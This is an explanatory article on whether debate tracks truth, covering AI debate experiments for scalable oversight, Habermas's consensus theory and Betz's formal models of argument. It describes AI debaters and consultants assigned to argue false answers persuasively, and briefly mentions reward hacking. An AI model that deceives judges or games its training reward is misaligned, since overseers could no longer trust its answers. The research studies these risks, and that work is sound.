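# Does argumentative debate track truth? Formal models, human judges and AI debate

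## What it means for a debate to track the truth

In a debate, opposing sides argue for rival answers to a question. Courts, parliaments and scientific meetings rely on debate on the assumption that when both sides argue as well as they can, the true or better-supported answer tends to win. Since 2018 this assumption has also mattered to research on artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers hope that people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors by having the systems argue with each other.

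In one debate from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first copy argued that the United States banned these flights and so held back an existing market. It pointed to Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered commercial service in 1976, and to a 1973 rule by the US aviation regulator against civil supersonic flight, which it attributed to worries about sonic booms. The second argued that the United States only paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. It said that research had never produced a reliable supersonic airliner, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers showed the exchange to members of the public and told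 them not to look anything up.

The two copies are the debaters, and the person who picks the winner is the judge. The protocol is the set of rules for the debate. Here both debaters wrote at the same time for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn, and neither could concede. The judge then chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Another protocol might let the judge ask questions or let the debaters quote documents. A result under one protocol need not hold under another.

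The second debater's remark about bans contains an implicit argument: nobody can ban what does not exist, and no working supersonic airliner existed, so the United States did not ban supersonic passenger flights. This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. But both premises are false. Concorde did carry passengers, and a government can ban something before it arrives. By the first debater's dates, the United States banned these flights three years before Concorde's first commercial flight. A judge who checks only whether the conclusion follows will miss the false premises, and a judge who knows little about aviation will probably need the other debater to point them out.

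Experimenters can score a verdict only if they independently know the right answer, called the ground truth. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from specialist sources and wrote a false counterpart for each, but no outside expert checked the pairs. The supersonic pair suggests that this matters a little. If the ban preceded commercial service, "existing market" overstates what was there, and a well-informed judge might hesitate over the statement that counts as correct. Such faults limit any protocol's score. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues put the limit at about 92.5% in an earlier experiment with questions about short stories, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), because their debaters thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong.

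### Agreement, justification and truth

A debate can bring people to agree, give them better reasons for their beliefs, or move those beliefs closer to the truth, but none of these results guarantees the others.

Suppose Ana and Ben argue over three true sentences: a supersonic airliner carried paying passengers in the 1970s, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its territory, and Concorde was a British-French aircraft. Ana accepts the first two but thinks Concorde was purely French. Ben accepts only the third, because he thinks Concorde was a prototype that never entered service. They disagree about all three. Ana is right about two of the sentences and Ben about one, so their average accuracy is one half.

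If Ben, the more forceful talker, persuades Ana on every point, they agree completely, but their average accuracy drops to one third. If Ana instead consults a normally reliable encyclopaedia in which a misprint credits Concorde to France alone, her false belief rests on better evidence than before, but Ben's beliefs don't change and neither of them is closer to the truth. Finally, suppose both of them wrongly thought that no aircraft broke the sound barrier before 1950, and Ben changes his mind because of a coin toss. He has gained a true belief without any reason for it, and he now disagrees with Ana on a point where they used to agree.

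Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, keep two of these scores apart in their simulations. One is the share of sentences on which each debater is right, averaged over the pair. The other is the share on which the pair agree, whether or not they agree on something true. (Some philosophers would define truth itself through the agreement of ideal inquirers, a view that the next section takes up.)

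From here on, a debate procedure tracks the truth if true answers win, or beliefs move towards the truth, more reliably with the procedure than without it. This is a claim about rates over many disputes. A single debate that ends well is poor evidence for it, because chance can produce the same result, as the coin did for Ben.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, set a stricter standard. In their model, a non-negative number τ(q, a, w) measures how far an answer a to a question q is from the truth in a world w. Two debaters who know the world choose answers and argue under fixed rules. The judge can make one check on the world, and the answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome o. The debate is "ε-truth promoting" if, whenever both debaters play optimally, τ(q, o, w) ≤ ε in every world that might be the actual one. If ε = 0,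 it is simply truth promoting. This standard concerns the worst case and assumes perfect debaters, whereas truth-tracking concerns average results with debaters of any skill. A protocol that raises real judges' accuracy from 50% to 70% tracks the truth, even if a liar with a better strategy could beat it every time. The two standards hardly differ for a dispute over algebra or a game of Go, because anyone can see who won. In debates about restaurants or immigration policy, Kovařík and Carey note, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

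### Three settings

The word "debate" covers at least three activities, and findings about one of them do not transfer automatically to the others.

In some debates, the goal is for the debaters' own beliefs to become more accurate. Two colleagues who disagree about a diagnosis may each change their mind, and the debate has gone well if both end up nearer the truth. Handfield and colleagues model this case without a judge. Their debaters take turns giving arguments, and when an argument rules out what a debater believed, that debater changes as few opinions as possible. A good deal of work on language models also fits this case, because it has several copies of a model exchange answers to improve their own output. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, distinguish that work from debate meant to inform a weaker judge.

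In judge-mediated debate, two advocates argue for rival answers and only the judge's verdict counts, as in common-law trials. Michael and colleagues, who compare AI debate with litigation, list the usual complaints about litigation: outcomes depend on the advocates' skill and tricks, and American prosecutors tend to have more money and better access to evidence than the defence. Two copies of one AI model would at least be evenly matched. A participant who never gives way learns nothing in the first setting, but such stubbornness can be useful before a judge, who then hears the best case against each answer.

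A jury's or committee's decision depends on both its discussion and the rule that turns members' opinions into a decision. Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate and then discuss it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. The share who chose the true statement barely changed during the discussion, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. The researchers also sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted majority votes without discussion. These artificial groups were right 43.1% of the time based on their members' opinions before the debate and 62.5% based on their opinions after it. The improvement in accuracy seems to have come from reading the debate, while discussing it mostly made participants more confident.

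### The 2018 proposal

Most AI experiments on debate use the judge-mediated setting and trace back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their behaviour. This works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad, and a system that knows far more than its raters could get high ratings for answers that only look right. Irving and colleagues proposed having a second, equally capable system look for faults in the answers.

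In the debate game, two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the verdict supplies the training reward, so each system learns to argue in whatever way wins. Each system trains against a copy of itself, as the programs that taught themselves Go did. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer directly.

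The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this single line of objection and reply until they reach a point the judge can settle, so the judge does not have to weigh everything for and against the two places. In an idealised mathematical version of debate, a theorem that a later section explains shows that this lets a judge with limited computing power decide questions far too hard for it to solve alone.

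The scheme rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An informal game shows why someone might believe this. Two players see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and marks a small rectangle as the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, has to call the green patch a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie commits Bob to further claims about the picture, and revealing one pixel can expose any of them. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the honest player tended to win.

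Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns picking the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Without that commitment, the honest player won 74.4%, because the liar could change the lie during the game.

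In both games the players could not misreport a pixel once they had revealed it. Few real questions can be checked so reliably. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether the premise holds beyond statements that are easy to check, and whether people could judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues call whether it holds an empirical question, and OpenAI conceded that people might be poor judges who believe whatever they want to believe. The premise also omits that a refutation wins only if the judge follows and accepts it, so a lie that is easy to refute may still win. The premise is therefore a hypothesis that may well hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

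In the proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers so that they know one debater is defending a falsehood. Most also use existing models without training them through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained models through debate and found less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward).

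### Consultancy and other comparisons

If judges reach the right answer in 78% of debates, whether that is a good result depends on how often they would have been right without the debate. Michael and colleagues built their experiment around that comparison. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read the stories and show the judge short, verified quotations. Each question had two possible answers, and nearly all judges initially gave each answer a probability close to 50%.

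Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for a randomly assigned answer and so is right half the time. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as debaters, so that each round contained the same amount of text in both conditions. Consultancy was meant to imitate the worst case of training with human ratings, where one system presents one answer and a persuasive falsehood is rewarded as much as the truth.

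With people arguing, most of them experienced competitive debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With the AI model GPT-4 arguing, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The 78% was far above chance, but it was no evidence that the second debater helped. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the false answer and only 74% of the time if it defended the true one. Human consultants defending a false answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. The margin between debate and consultancy can therefore change with the consultant's skill at lying, even if the debates are equally good. The human result also needs some caution because the team introduced consultancy months after the debates had begun, with a partly different set of debaters, and could only partly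 control for these differences.

Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably too easy for debate to beat, because half the time the consultant's task is to mislead. To test whether debate adds anything, they included a condition in which the judge, in their case a weaker AI model, answers alone. In another condition the judge reads the source text directly, which shows how much debate could still improve. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did clearly better than the judge answering alone only where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

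Experimenters can also question the same judge before and after a debate or consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, participants who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their mean confidence rose from 57 to 73. Consultancy can even do harm, which makes any protocol compared with it look better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on claims about COVID-19 and measured how far their confidence shifted towards the true answer. For judges who began with mainstream views, debate moved it 15.3 points towards the truth, and consultancy moved it 12.6 points away.

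## Whether ideal agreement can define truth

Anyone who counts how often true answers win a debate assumes that an answer is true or false regardless of what the debaters end up believing. Some philosophers hold instead that a statement is true because people would agree on it if they investigated and argued under good enough conditions.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave this view its classic form in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878). He described scientists who measure the speed of light by different methods. Their results differ at first but converge as each scientist's method improves. Peirce defined the truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is bound to agree on in the end. On this definition, everyone alive today can still be wrong, because the end of inquiry may be far off.

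Peirce's scientists converge mainly because they measure things. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) replaced measurement with argument. In the early 1970s, above all in the essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth", 1973), he held that a statement is true if everyone else would potentially assent to it. Beckermann, in *Die realistischen Voraussetzungen der Konsenstheorie von J. Habermas* (1972), an early critique, reconstructs his argument against the realist view that truth is a match between a statement and reality. Asked what reality is, the realist can only point to what is the case, but to claim that something is the case is already to claim that a statement is true, so the explanation is circular. The argument is not very strong, since the world may well be independent of our statements even if we need statements to describe it.

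### The ideal speech situation

People agree on all sorts of falsehoods, so Habermas needed a way to tell a true consensus from a false one. He first proposed that the agreement of competent judges is what counts. But a competent judge has to be sincere, and whether someone is sincere is itself a question of fact, which competent judges would have to settle. Habermas noticed this circle and turned from the quality of the judges to the conditions of their conversation. He called a conversation free of all inner and outer compulsion an "ideal speech situation", and held that any consensus people reach in one counts as true. In the 1971 text that Beckermann discusses, this freedom consists of equal chances for all participants:

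1. to start a discussion and keep it going through statement and reply, question and answer;
2. to offer interpretations, assertions, explanations and justifications, and to defend or refute them, so that no preconception escapes criticism for good;
3. to express their own attitudes, feelings and intentions;
4. to command and refuse, permit and forbid, make and accept promises, and give and demand an account of what someone has done.

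The last two conditions are meant to keep speakers from deceiving themselves or others about what they mean. For example, an employee who takes orders from a colleague all day might not contradict that colleague in a meeting. All four conditions concern the relations between speakers, and none requires them to be clever or to have good evidence.

On the consensus theory, a statement is true because everyone would agree on it in an ideal debate, whereas a realist treats that agreement as at best strong evidence. On this theory, an ideal debate cannot miss the truth, just as a chess game played by the rules cannot produce the wrong winner. Real debates can still go wrong by falling short of the ideal. When Ben talks Ana into his mistakes about Concorde, a consensus theorist can reply that their agreement doesn't count because Ana never had an equal chance to object. If the theory is right,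 an experimenter's ground truth stands in for the result of an ideal debate that nobody has held.

### Objections to the consensus theory

Suppose that two groups reach opposite conclusions and each believes it debated fairly. To learn which conclusion is true, someone has to find out which group met the four conditions. That is another factual question, so by the theory's own standard it calls for another ideal debate, whose conditions someone would also have to check. Beckermann concludes that the ideal speech situation leads back into the circle it was meant to avoid. A defender could answer that a definition of truth doesn't have to provide a test for it, just as water was H₂O before anyone could test for it. This answer saves the definition but gives up the purpose for which Habermas had introduced the conditions, which was to tell true consensus from false.

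Beckermann also asks why the better argument should win under these conditions, and why a debate that the better argument wins should end in the truth. He finds no answer to the first question in Habermas's text. A realist can easily answer the second, because on a realist view a good argument supplies evidence of how things are. But if truth is only final agreement, an argument can only be good by persuading people, so there is no difference between a sound argument and one that merely persuades. The theorist could add a fifth condition, that the speakers weigh the evidence correctly. But "correctly" seems to mean "in a way that leads to the truth", which would make the definition of truth circular.

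Another difficulty is that some truths may be impossible for anyone to justify. The number of raindrops that fell on Paris on 1 March 1700 was either odd or even, but no evidence survives to show which. Peirce knew of such cases. His reply, which is more a hope than an argument, was that nobody can be sure a meaningful question would stay unanswered if inquiry went on long enough. Beckermann remarks that Habermas does not even consider the possibility that the participants never agree.

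Defining truth as what ideal speakers would agree on fails even if those speakers have all the evidence an observer could have collected at the time. The sentence "The number was odd, and nobody ever had any reason to think so" may well be true. But speakers with evidence that the number was odd would have a reason to think so, which would make the second half of the sentence false in their situation. They would therefore reject the sentence even if it is true.

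Finally, people can agree on an error without any unfairness. If the misprint crediting Concorde to France alone had appeared in every surviving book, people with equal chances to speak, under no pressure and with nothing to hide, would study the books and agree on a falsehood. A defender could reply that an ideal debate has no time limit and is open to everyone, so someone would eventually look for the British factory. Perhaps so, but then finding the factory would correct the error, and the debate would only spread the news. Of the objections here, this one seems to me the most damaging for factual questions, because it shows that people can agree on something false even under ideal conditions.

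### Habermas's revision

Habermas came to see the difficulties and never allowed "Wahrheitstheorien" to appear in English, according to an archived edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. In "Truth and Justification" (1999, in English 2003), he gave up the idea that ideal consensus makes factual statements true. He held instead that the objective world makes them true, although people can state facts about it only in the terms of their language. His colleague Karl-Otto Apel, who defended a similar consensus theory, accused him of abandoning it.

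In Habermas's revised account, argument has a narrower role. People usually just act on their beliefs. An engineer relies on a figure for an alloy's strength, and she and her colleagues argue about it only after a part cracks. Habermas tends to keep action and argument apart here, but as the archived Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, scientists test a claim by combining argument with experiments. The engineers would presumably test more samples before deciding whether the figure was right.

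The conditions of ideal speech still have a weaker role, as assumptions that participants in a debate have to make if they are to take its result seriously. In 2005 Habermas named four as the most important: nobody with something relevant to contribute is left out, everyone has an equal voice, participants are free to speak their honest opinion without deception or self-deception, and nothing in the procedure coerces them. Real debates rarely satisfy all of these, and nobody can certify that one has, but an obvious breach is a reason to distrust the result. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), Habermas regretted the phrase "ideal speech situation" because it turned these assumptions into a thing.

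On this later view, a good debate supplies justification. Habermas (2009) writes in *Rationalitäts- und Sprachtheorie* that a belief is rational if there are good reasons for it, whether or not it is true, and that where people disagree about the reasons, only a regulated exchange of arguments can show which are good. A faultless debate may therefore end in a false answer. Researchers have to investigate how often debates of a given kind do so, because no definition of truth can settle that in advance.

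### Judging arguments by the beliefs they produce

Other philosophers hold an epistemological theory of argument, in which an argument is good if it can lead people to a justified belief in its conclusion, whether or not they would all agree. Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher quoted in *Truth and the virtue of arguments* (Pinto, 2013), held that a good argument can pass justification from its premises to its conclusion. In earlier work he had made true belief the goal. He saw little conflict between the two goals because, as a reliabilist, he thought, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

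Lumer (2026), in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, develops the theory in detail and justifies it on the practical grounds that people need true beliefs to find their way around and to plan, and arguments are tools for getting them. In Lumer's account, a good argument is a checklist of everything the listener has to verify to recognise that the conclusion is true or at least probable. A good deductive argument must have true premises that logically imply the conclusion. Someone must also be able to learn something from it, which rules out circular arguments. To convince a particular listener, the argument must also use premises the listener already knows to be true, and the step to the conclusion must be small enough for the listener to follow.

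The argument that nobody can ban a supersonic airliner that doesn't exist is valid, but a listener who checked its premises would find them false.

The main competing theory is pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam. They regard argumentation as a way to resolve a difference of opinion, and they drew up rules for a "critical discussion" for doing this. In an opening stage, the parties agree on which premises and forms of inference to accept. They define a fallacy as a violation of the rules, whatever its effect on anyone's beliefs.

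Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, uses the gambler's fallacy to argue against this approach. In his example, two people accept the inference that a fair coin is due to land tails after a long run of heads, and they use it to agree on a conclusion. By the pragma-dialectical rules they have committed no fallacy, although the chance of tails is still one half. Lumer also objects to the rule that a party must withdraw a claim it cannot defend using the shared starting points. An astronomer arguing with someone who rejects all telescope observations may have to withdraw claims for which she has excellent evidence. Lumer calls this "a dictatorship of the ignorant". The philosopher David Botting, whose defence of pragma-dialectics Lumer was answering, granted that the rule is too strict.

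Lumer is a party to this dispute, and his opponents have more arguments than Botting gave. Bart Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar, two pragma-dialecticians whom Lumer quotes, say that their theory concerns how to defend a standpoint against someone with particular commitments, not how to find true theories. The advice to "start from true premises" is also useless to people who disagree about the premises, because each thinks they already follow it, whereas both can follow the rule "answer the objection or withdraw the claim". Experts' own standards change as well. Lumer himself mentions that appeals to divine revelation once carried great weight in argument and that serious researchers no longer accept them.

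The best answer to this is that a standard can be correct even if the people in a dispute find it hard to apply. Gamblers who agree that tails is due lose money at the same rate as gamblers who never discussed it. In practice the two theories often recommend the same thing, because Lumer also wants an arguer to begin from premises the listener already has good reason to believe. They differ when the shared premises or inferences are bad. The epistemological standard is more useful for judge-mediated debate, because the two advocates usually disagree to the end and the aim is for the judge to reach the right answer.

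### What a moral debate could track

Lumer still counts Habermas among the "consensualists". The label fits Habermas's view of morality, but not his later view of factual truth. He continued to hold that a moral norm is right if everyone would agree to it in a sufficiently reasonable discussion, and that no moral facts exist independently of that agreement.

People may disagree about whether airlines may fly supersonic jets over inhabited land, which saves passengers a few hours but makes the people below put up with sonic booms. Much of the disagreement may be about facts, such as how loud the booms are and whether they break windows, which a debate can get right or wrong in the ordinary sense. But people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the flights are permissible.

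Moral realists hold that a moral question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone would accept. On this view, a debate tracks the truth if it tends to move people towards that answer. This is hard to test because an experimenter has no answer key for questions about permissible noise, and a panel of ethicists would only supply more opinions.

A discourse theorist would ask what everyone affected could agree to. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas* gives his principle (U), under which a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. Both the passengers and the people under the flight path would have to be able to accept a rule that permits the flights. A real debate can fail this standard, for example if it leaves out the people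 under the flight path or if the airline employs half of them. For the same reason, a group's approval of a statement drafted by the AI mediator named after Habermas would not by itself show that the statement is right.

The objection from shared error is weaker here than it was for Concorde, because there is nothing like the factory to check the agreement against. Other objections remain. Habermas tried to derive (U) from the rules that anyone who argues must accept, but almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works. Also, not everyone affected can take part, because some of them are in a coma or not yet born. Habermas therefore allows the participants to imagine the viewpoints of absent people. Critics have pointed out that if two people in a room may speak for everyone else, it is hard to see what they can do that one careful person could not do alone.

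The philosopher Christopher McMahon raises a further problem, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia. If a norm is valid only through a joint judgement, with each participant waiting for all the others to decide, then nobody has a reason of their own to accept or reject it. If the participants instead judge separately and happen to agree, each must already have had reason to think the norm acceptable, and their agreement seems to add little.

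Someone who accepts neither moral facts nor (U) may still want their moral views to fit together. John Rawls called this goal "reflective equilibrium", which a person reaches by adjusting general principles and considered judgements about particular cases until they no longer conflict. A resident who wants to ban the booms but defends the motorcycle races at the edge of town holds conflicting views, and an opponent in a debate is likely to point this out. By this standard a debate succeeds if it exposes such conflicts and helps people to remove them, even if they still disagree afterwards. The resident may stop defending the races while a neighbour with the same conflict comes to tolerate the booms, and both will then hold coherent views. The debate can track which combinations of views can still be held without conflict, and a sentence's degree of justification is the share of those combinations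 in which it is true.

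## How valid arguments rule out false positions

The philosopher Gregor Betz built a computer model of debate around such combinations of views. In *Debate Dynamics* (Betz, 2013), he used it to study whether arguing leads opponents to agree and whether it brings them closer to the truth. The model has no judge. Handfield and colleagues based their simulations on it.

Each debate concerns a list of sentences. A position assigns true or false to every sentence on the list, so a debate over three sentences has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 positions. An argument has one or more premises and a conclusion. *Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism* (Betz, 2011) sets out the rule that anyone who counts all the premises as true must also count the conclusion as true. A position that breaks this rule for any argument given so far is untenable. A debater who holds an untenable position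 moves to the nearest tenable one, changing their mind about as few sentences as possible.

Most people have opinions on only some of the sentences. Betz calls their positions partial, and he counts a partial position as coherent if it can be extended to all the sentences without breaking the rule. This test can reveal conflicts that no single argument shows. In one of his examples, someone accepts A but rejects B and C. One argument runs "A and not D, so B", and another runs "A and D, so C". Because this person accepts A, they can reject B only if they accept D, and they can reject C only if they reject D. Their position is therefore incoherent, even though they have no opinion on D.

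### An example with three sentences

Suppose some colleagues disagree about how Ana got to a meeting in the city. They argue over three sentences:

- p: Ana took the train.
- q: Ana bought a combined bus and train ticket.
- r: Ana drove her car that day.

In fact p and q are true and r is false. The colleagues give four arguments, one after another:

1. "p, so q." The station sold only combined tickets that day.
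2. "q, so not r." The ticket covered the bus to the station, so she left the car at home.
3. "Not p, so r." The city is too far to walk to, so if she didn't take the train, she drove.
4. "r, so p." The roads into the city were closed, so if she drove at all, it was to the station.

The argument "p, so q" removes the two positions in which p is true and q is false. Six remain, including all those in which p is false. Each of the next two arguments removes two more, and "r, so p" removes the last false position.

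*Reasoning with False Evidence* (Günth-Stiegeler, 2023) gives the degree of justification of a sentence h as DOJ(h) = σₕ/σ, where σ is the number of tenable positions and σₕ is the number of those in which h is true. Degrees of justification obey the axioms of probability. Inferential density measures how far the arguments have reduced the number of tenable positions. For n sentences it is (n − log₂ σ)/n, which is 0 when every position is tenable and 1 when only one is left.

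| Argument added | Tenable positions | Degree of justification of p | Inferential density | Average share of correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| p, so q | 6 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 50% |
| q, so not r | 4 | 1/4 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Not p, so r | 2 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 56% |
| r, so p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The degree of justification of p falls to 1/4 before it rises to 1, although p is true and none of the arguments excludes the truth. An argument that uses p as a premise can only remove positions in which p is true, so it lowers p's degree of justification. An argument that has p as its conclusion can only remove positions in which p is false, so it raises that degree. Someone who draws many consequences from a true claim before defending it will therefore make the claim seem less justified for a while.

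### How valid arguments can lead a debater away from the truth

Cara, one of the colleagues, first believes that Ana took the train, did not buy a combined ticket and did not drive. Two of these three beliefs are true. Then she hears the argument "p, so q", which rules out her position. If she accepts that Ana bought the ticket, all three of her beliefs will be true. If she decides instead that Ana didn't take the train, only her belief that Ana didn't drive will be true. Each option changes one belief, so the rule of nearest revision allows both.

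Suppose Cara stops believing that Ana took the train. The argument "q, so not r" does not affect her, because she doesn't believe Ana had a ticket. But "not p, so r" rules out her new position, and the nearest tenable one is that Ana drove, without a train journey or a ticket. Cara is now wrong about all three sentences. Finally, "r, so p" rules out that position, leaving only the truth. The number of sentences she gets right falls from two to one, stays at one, falls to zero and then rises to three.

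Handfield and colleagues measure the truthlikeness of a debater's position by the share of sentences the debater gets right. The last column of the table gives the average share for eight debaters, one starting on each of the eight positions, who toss a coin when two revisions are equally small. The average doesn't change when they hear "p, so q" or "not p, so r", and most of the improvement comes with the final argument.

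A valid argument can even lower the average number of correct beliefs. If someone opens the debate with "p and q, so not r", this rules out only the position in which all three sentences are true. A debater who holds that position may be right about two of the sentences. In that case, one of the three positions that are one change away is the truth, but each of the other two gets only one sentence right. If the debater picks among the three at random, the expected number of correct beliefs falls from 2 to 5/3.

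The same calculation shows why debaters generally drift towards the truth. In the simple case of an opening argument that removes a single position, the whole gain arises because no valid argument can dislodge a debater who is already right. Suppose the debater who holds the removed position is wrong about d of the n sentences. Of the n neighbouring positions, d are closer to the truth and n − d are further from it, so the expected change in the number of correct beliefs is (2d − n)/n. With three sentences, a debater who is wrong about one loses a third of a correct belief on average, one who is wrong about two gains a third, and one who is wrong about all three gains one. The average over the seven false positions is a gain of 1/7. If an argument could also remove the true position, the debater who held it would lose one correct belief, and the average over all eight positions would be zero.

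Handfield and colleagues observe a "monotonic approach towards truth" when all arguments are valid. This pattern can hold for average accuracy over many random debates, but for the same reason it doesn't hold for every debater or every argument.

Agreement is an unreliable sign of truth for much of the debate. Before anyone argues, two debaters who chose their positions at random and agree have a 1 in 8 chance of being right about everything, the same as one debater alone. After "not p, so r", only two positions remain, the truth and its exact opposite, and about 56% of debaters who started at random hold the true one. If two of them started independently and now agree, the chance that they hold the truth is 0.5625²/(0.5625² + 0.4375²), or about 62%. Their agreement is some evidence of truth, but it leaves a 38% chance that both are wrong about every sentence. Arguments also need not produce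 agreement. Kopecky (2025) found in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* that simulated debaters can polarise even when they all argue and revise rationally.

### Degree of justification as a sign of truth

In principle, debaters can work out degrees of justification, though they can't look up the truthlikeness of their own positions. In a 2015 paper on evidence and argument, which Günth-Stiegeler summarises, Betz tested whether a high degree of justification is a good sign that a sentence is true. He took 1,000 simulated debates from his book, each with 20 sentences and no arguments at the start. The computer then added randomly constructed arguments. Betz picked the truth at random from the positions still tenable at the end. For each sentence, he then revealed the truth about the other 19 one by one, in random order, as evidence.

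Given some evidence, a sentence's degree of justification is the share of the tenable positions fitting that evidence in which the sentence is true. Suppose a neighbour saw Ana's car in the driveway all day, so the colleagues know that she didn't drive (r is false). Before they start arguing, the degree of justification of p, that she took the train, is 1/2 with or without this evidence. Once they have heard "not p, so r", the only tenable position in which she didn't drive is the true one, so p has a degree of 1. Without the neighbour's evidence, it would still be 1/2.

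In the simulations, the frequency of true sentences almost exactly matched their degree of justification. For example, about 70% of the sentences with a degree of 0.7 were true. This held regardless of the number of arguments or the amount of evidence. The match alone doesn't make the degree useful, since someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is also right about the frequency. Arguments and evidence help because they push degrees towards 0 or 1, and Betz found that both made it easier to tell true sentences from false ones.

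The match between degree and frequency nearly follows from the simulation's design, which makes it less impressive. If the truth is drawn at random from the tenable positions, as it is in the simulation but not outside it, then a sentence that is true in 70% of those positions has a 70% chance of being true.

A more serious difficulty is that the degree of justification depends on which sentences people have mentioned. After "p, so q" and "q, so not r", p, the sentence that Ana took the train, has a degree of 1/4. Suppose someone gives ten new arguments for p, each with a different premise that nobody has any evidence for, such as "if a certain stranger saw her on the platform, she took the train" or "if her phone connected to the train's wifi, she took the train". When p is true, each of the ten premises can be true or false, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tenable positions. When p is false, all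 ten must be false, which leaves three. The degree of p rises to 1,024/1,027, or 99.7%, although nobody has learned anything about the stranger or the phone. This happens because the calculation gives every premise an even chance of being true until somebody argues otherwise. A debater or judge who relied on the degree of justification could therefore be misled by many unsupported arguments.

### False evidence

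Betz's test used only true evidence. Günth-Stiegeler repeated the analysis with 100%, 80% or 60% true evidence. As the share of false evidence grew, more true sentences received low degrees and more false sentences received high ones. The mismatch between degree and frequency was largest for degrees near 0 and 1, where a debater would have felt most certain.

She also used the degree of justification as a test for accepting sentences, with the threshold set so that a quarter of all true sentences passed. She counted the test as reliable if no more than 5% of false sentences also passed. When all the evidence was true, the test was reliable at every inferential density she examined, provided there was enough evidence. When 80% of the evidence was true, it was reliable only at a density of 0.45. At that density, about 2,000 of the roughly one million original positions on 20 sentences are still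 tenable. When 60% of the evidence was true, the test was never reliable, and more evidence didn't improve it.

Günth-Stiegeler compared this test with two others that measure how much the evidence changes a sentence's degree of justification. Scientists often reason this way, but the plain degree of justification was the better guide. Evidence can raise a sentence's degree and still leave it low. After the first two arguments about Ana's journey, the neighbour's evidence raises p from 1/4 to 1/3, but p still looks more likely to be false than true.

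The example also shows that valid arguments can spread an error from false evidence to other sentences before further arguments expose it. Suppose the neighbour mistook another car for Ana's and reports that she drove. Once the colleagues have heard "not p, so r", the only tenable position in which she drove is the one in which she didn't take the train. The degree of p is now 0, so the mistaken report has made them certain of a second falsehood. The argument "r, so p" then leaves no tenable position in which she drove, and they have to give up the neighbour's report.

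To see how a real debate compares, Günth-Stiegeler reconstructed the Great Devonian Controversy, in which geologists argued from about 1834 to 1841 over the age of the older rocks in Devonshire. They had to revise their evidence as well as their theories, and no two of the main participants ever accepted exactly the same evidence. At the start, each participant's dating had a degree of justification of 1, given the evidence he accepted. All of them sometimes moved towards the eventual consensus and sometimes away from it, much as Cara did with the truth.

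For each participant and stage, Günth-Stiegeler calculated how often the datings best supported by that person's evidence were close to the final consensus. In the early stages they were close at most half the time for every participant, but by the end they always were. She had to measure progress against the consensus because the model contains no independent information about the age of the rocks. The consensus seems a fair substitute in this dispute, since it introduced the Devonian period, which geologists still use. But a reconstruction of one successful controversy can't show how often scientists settle on a mistake.

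### What the guarantee depends on

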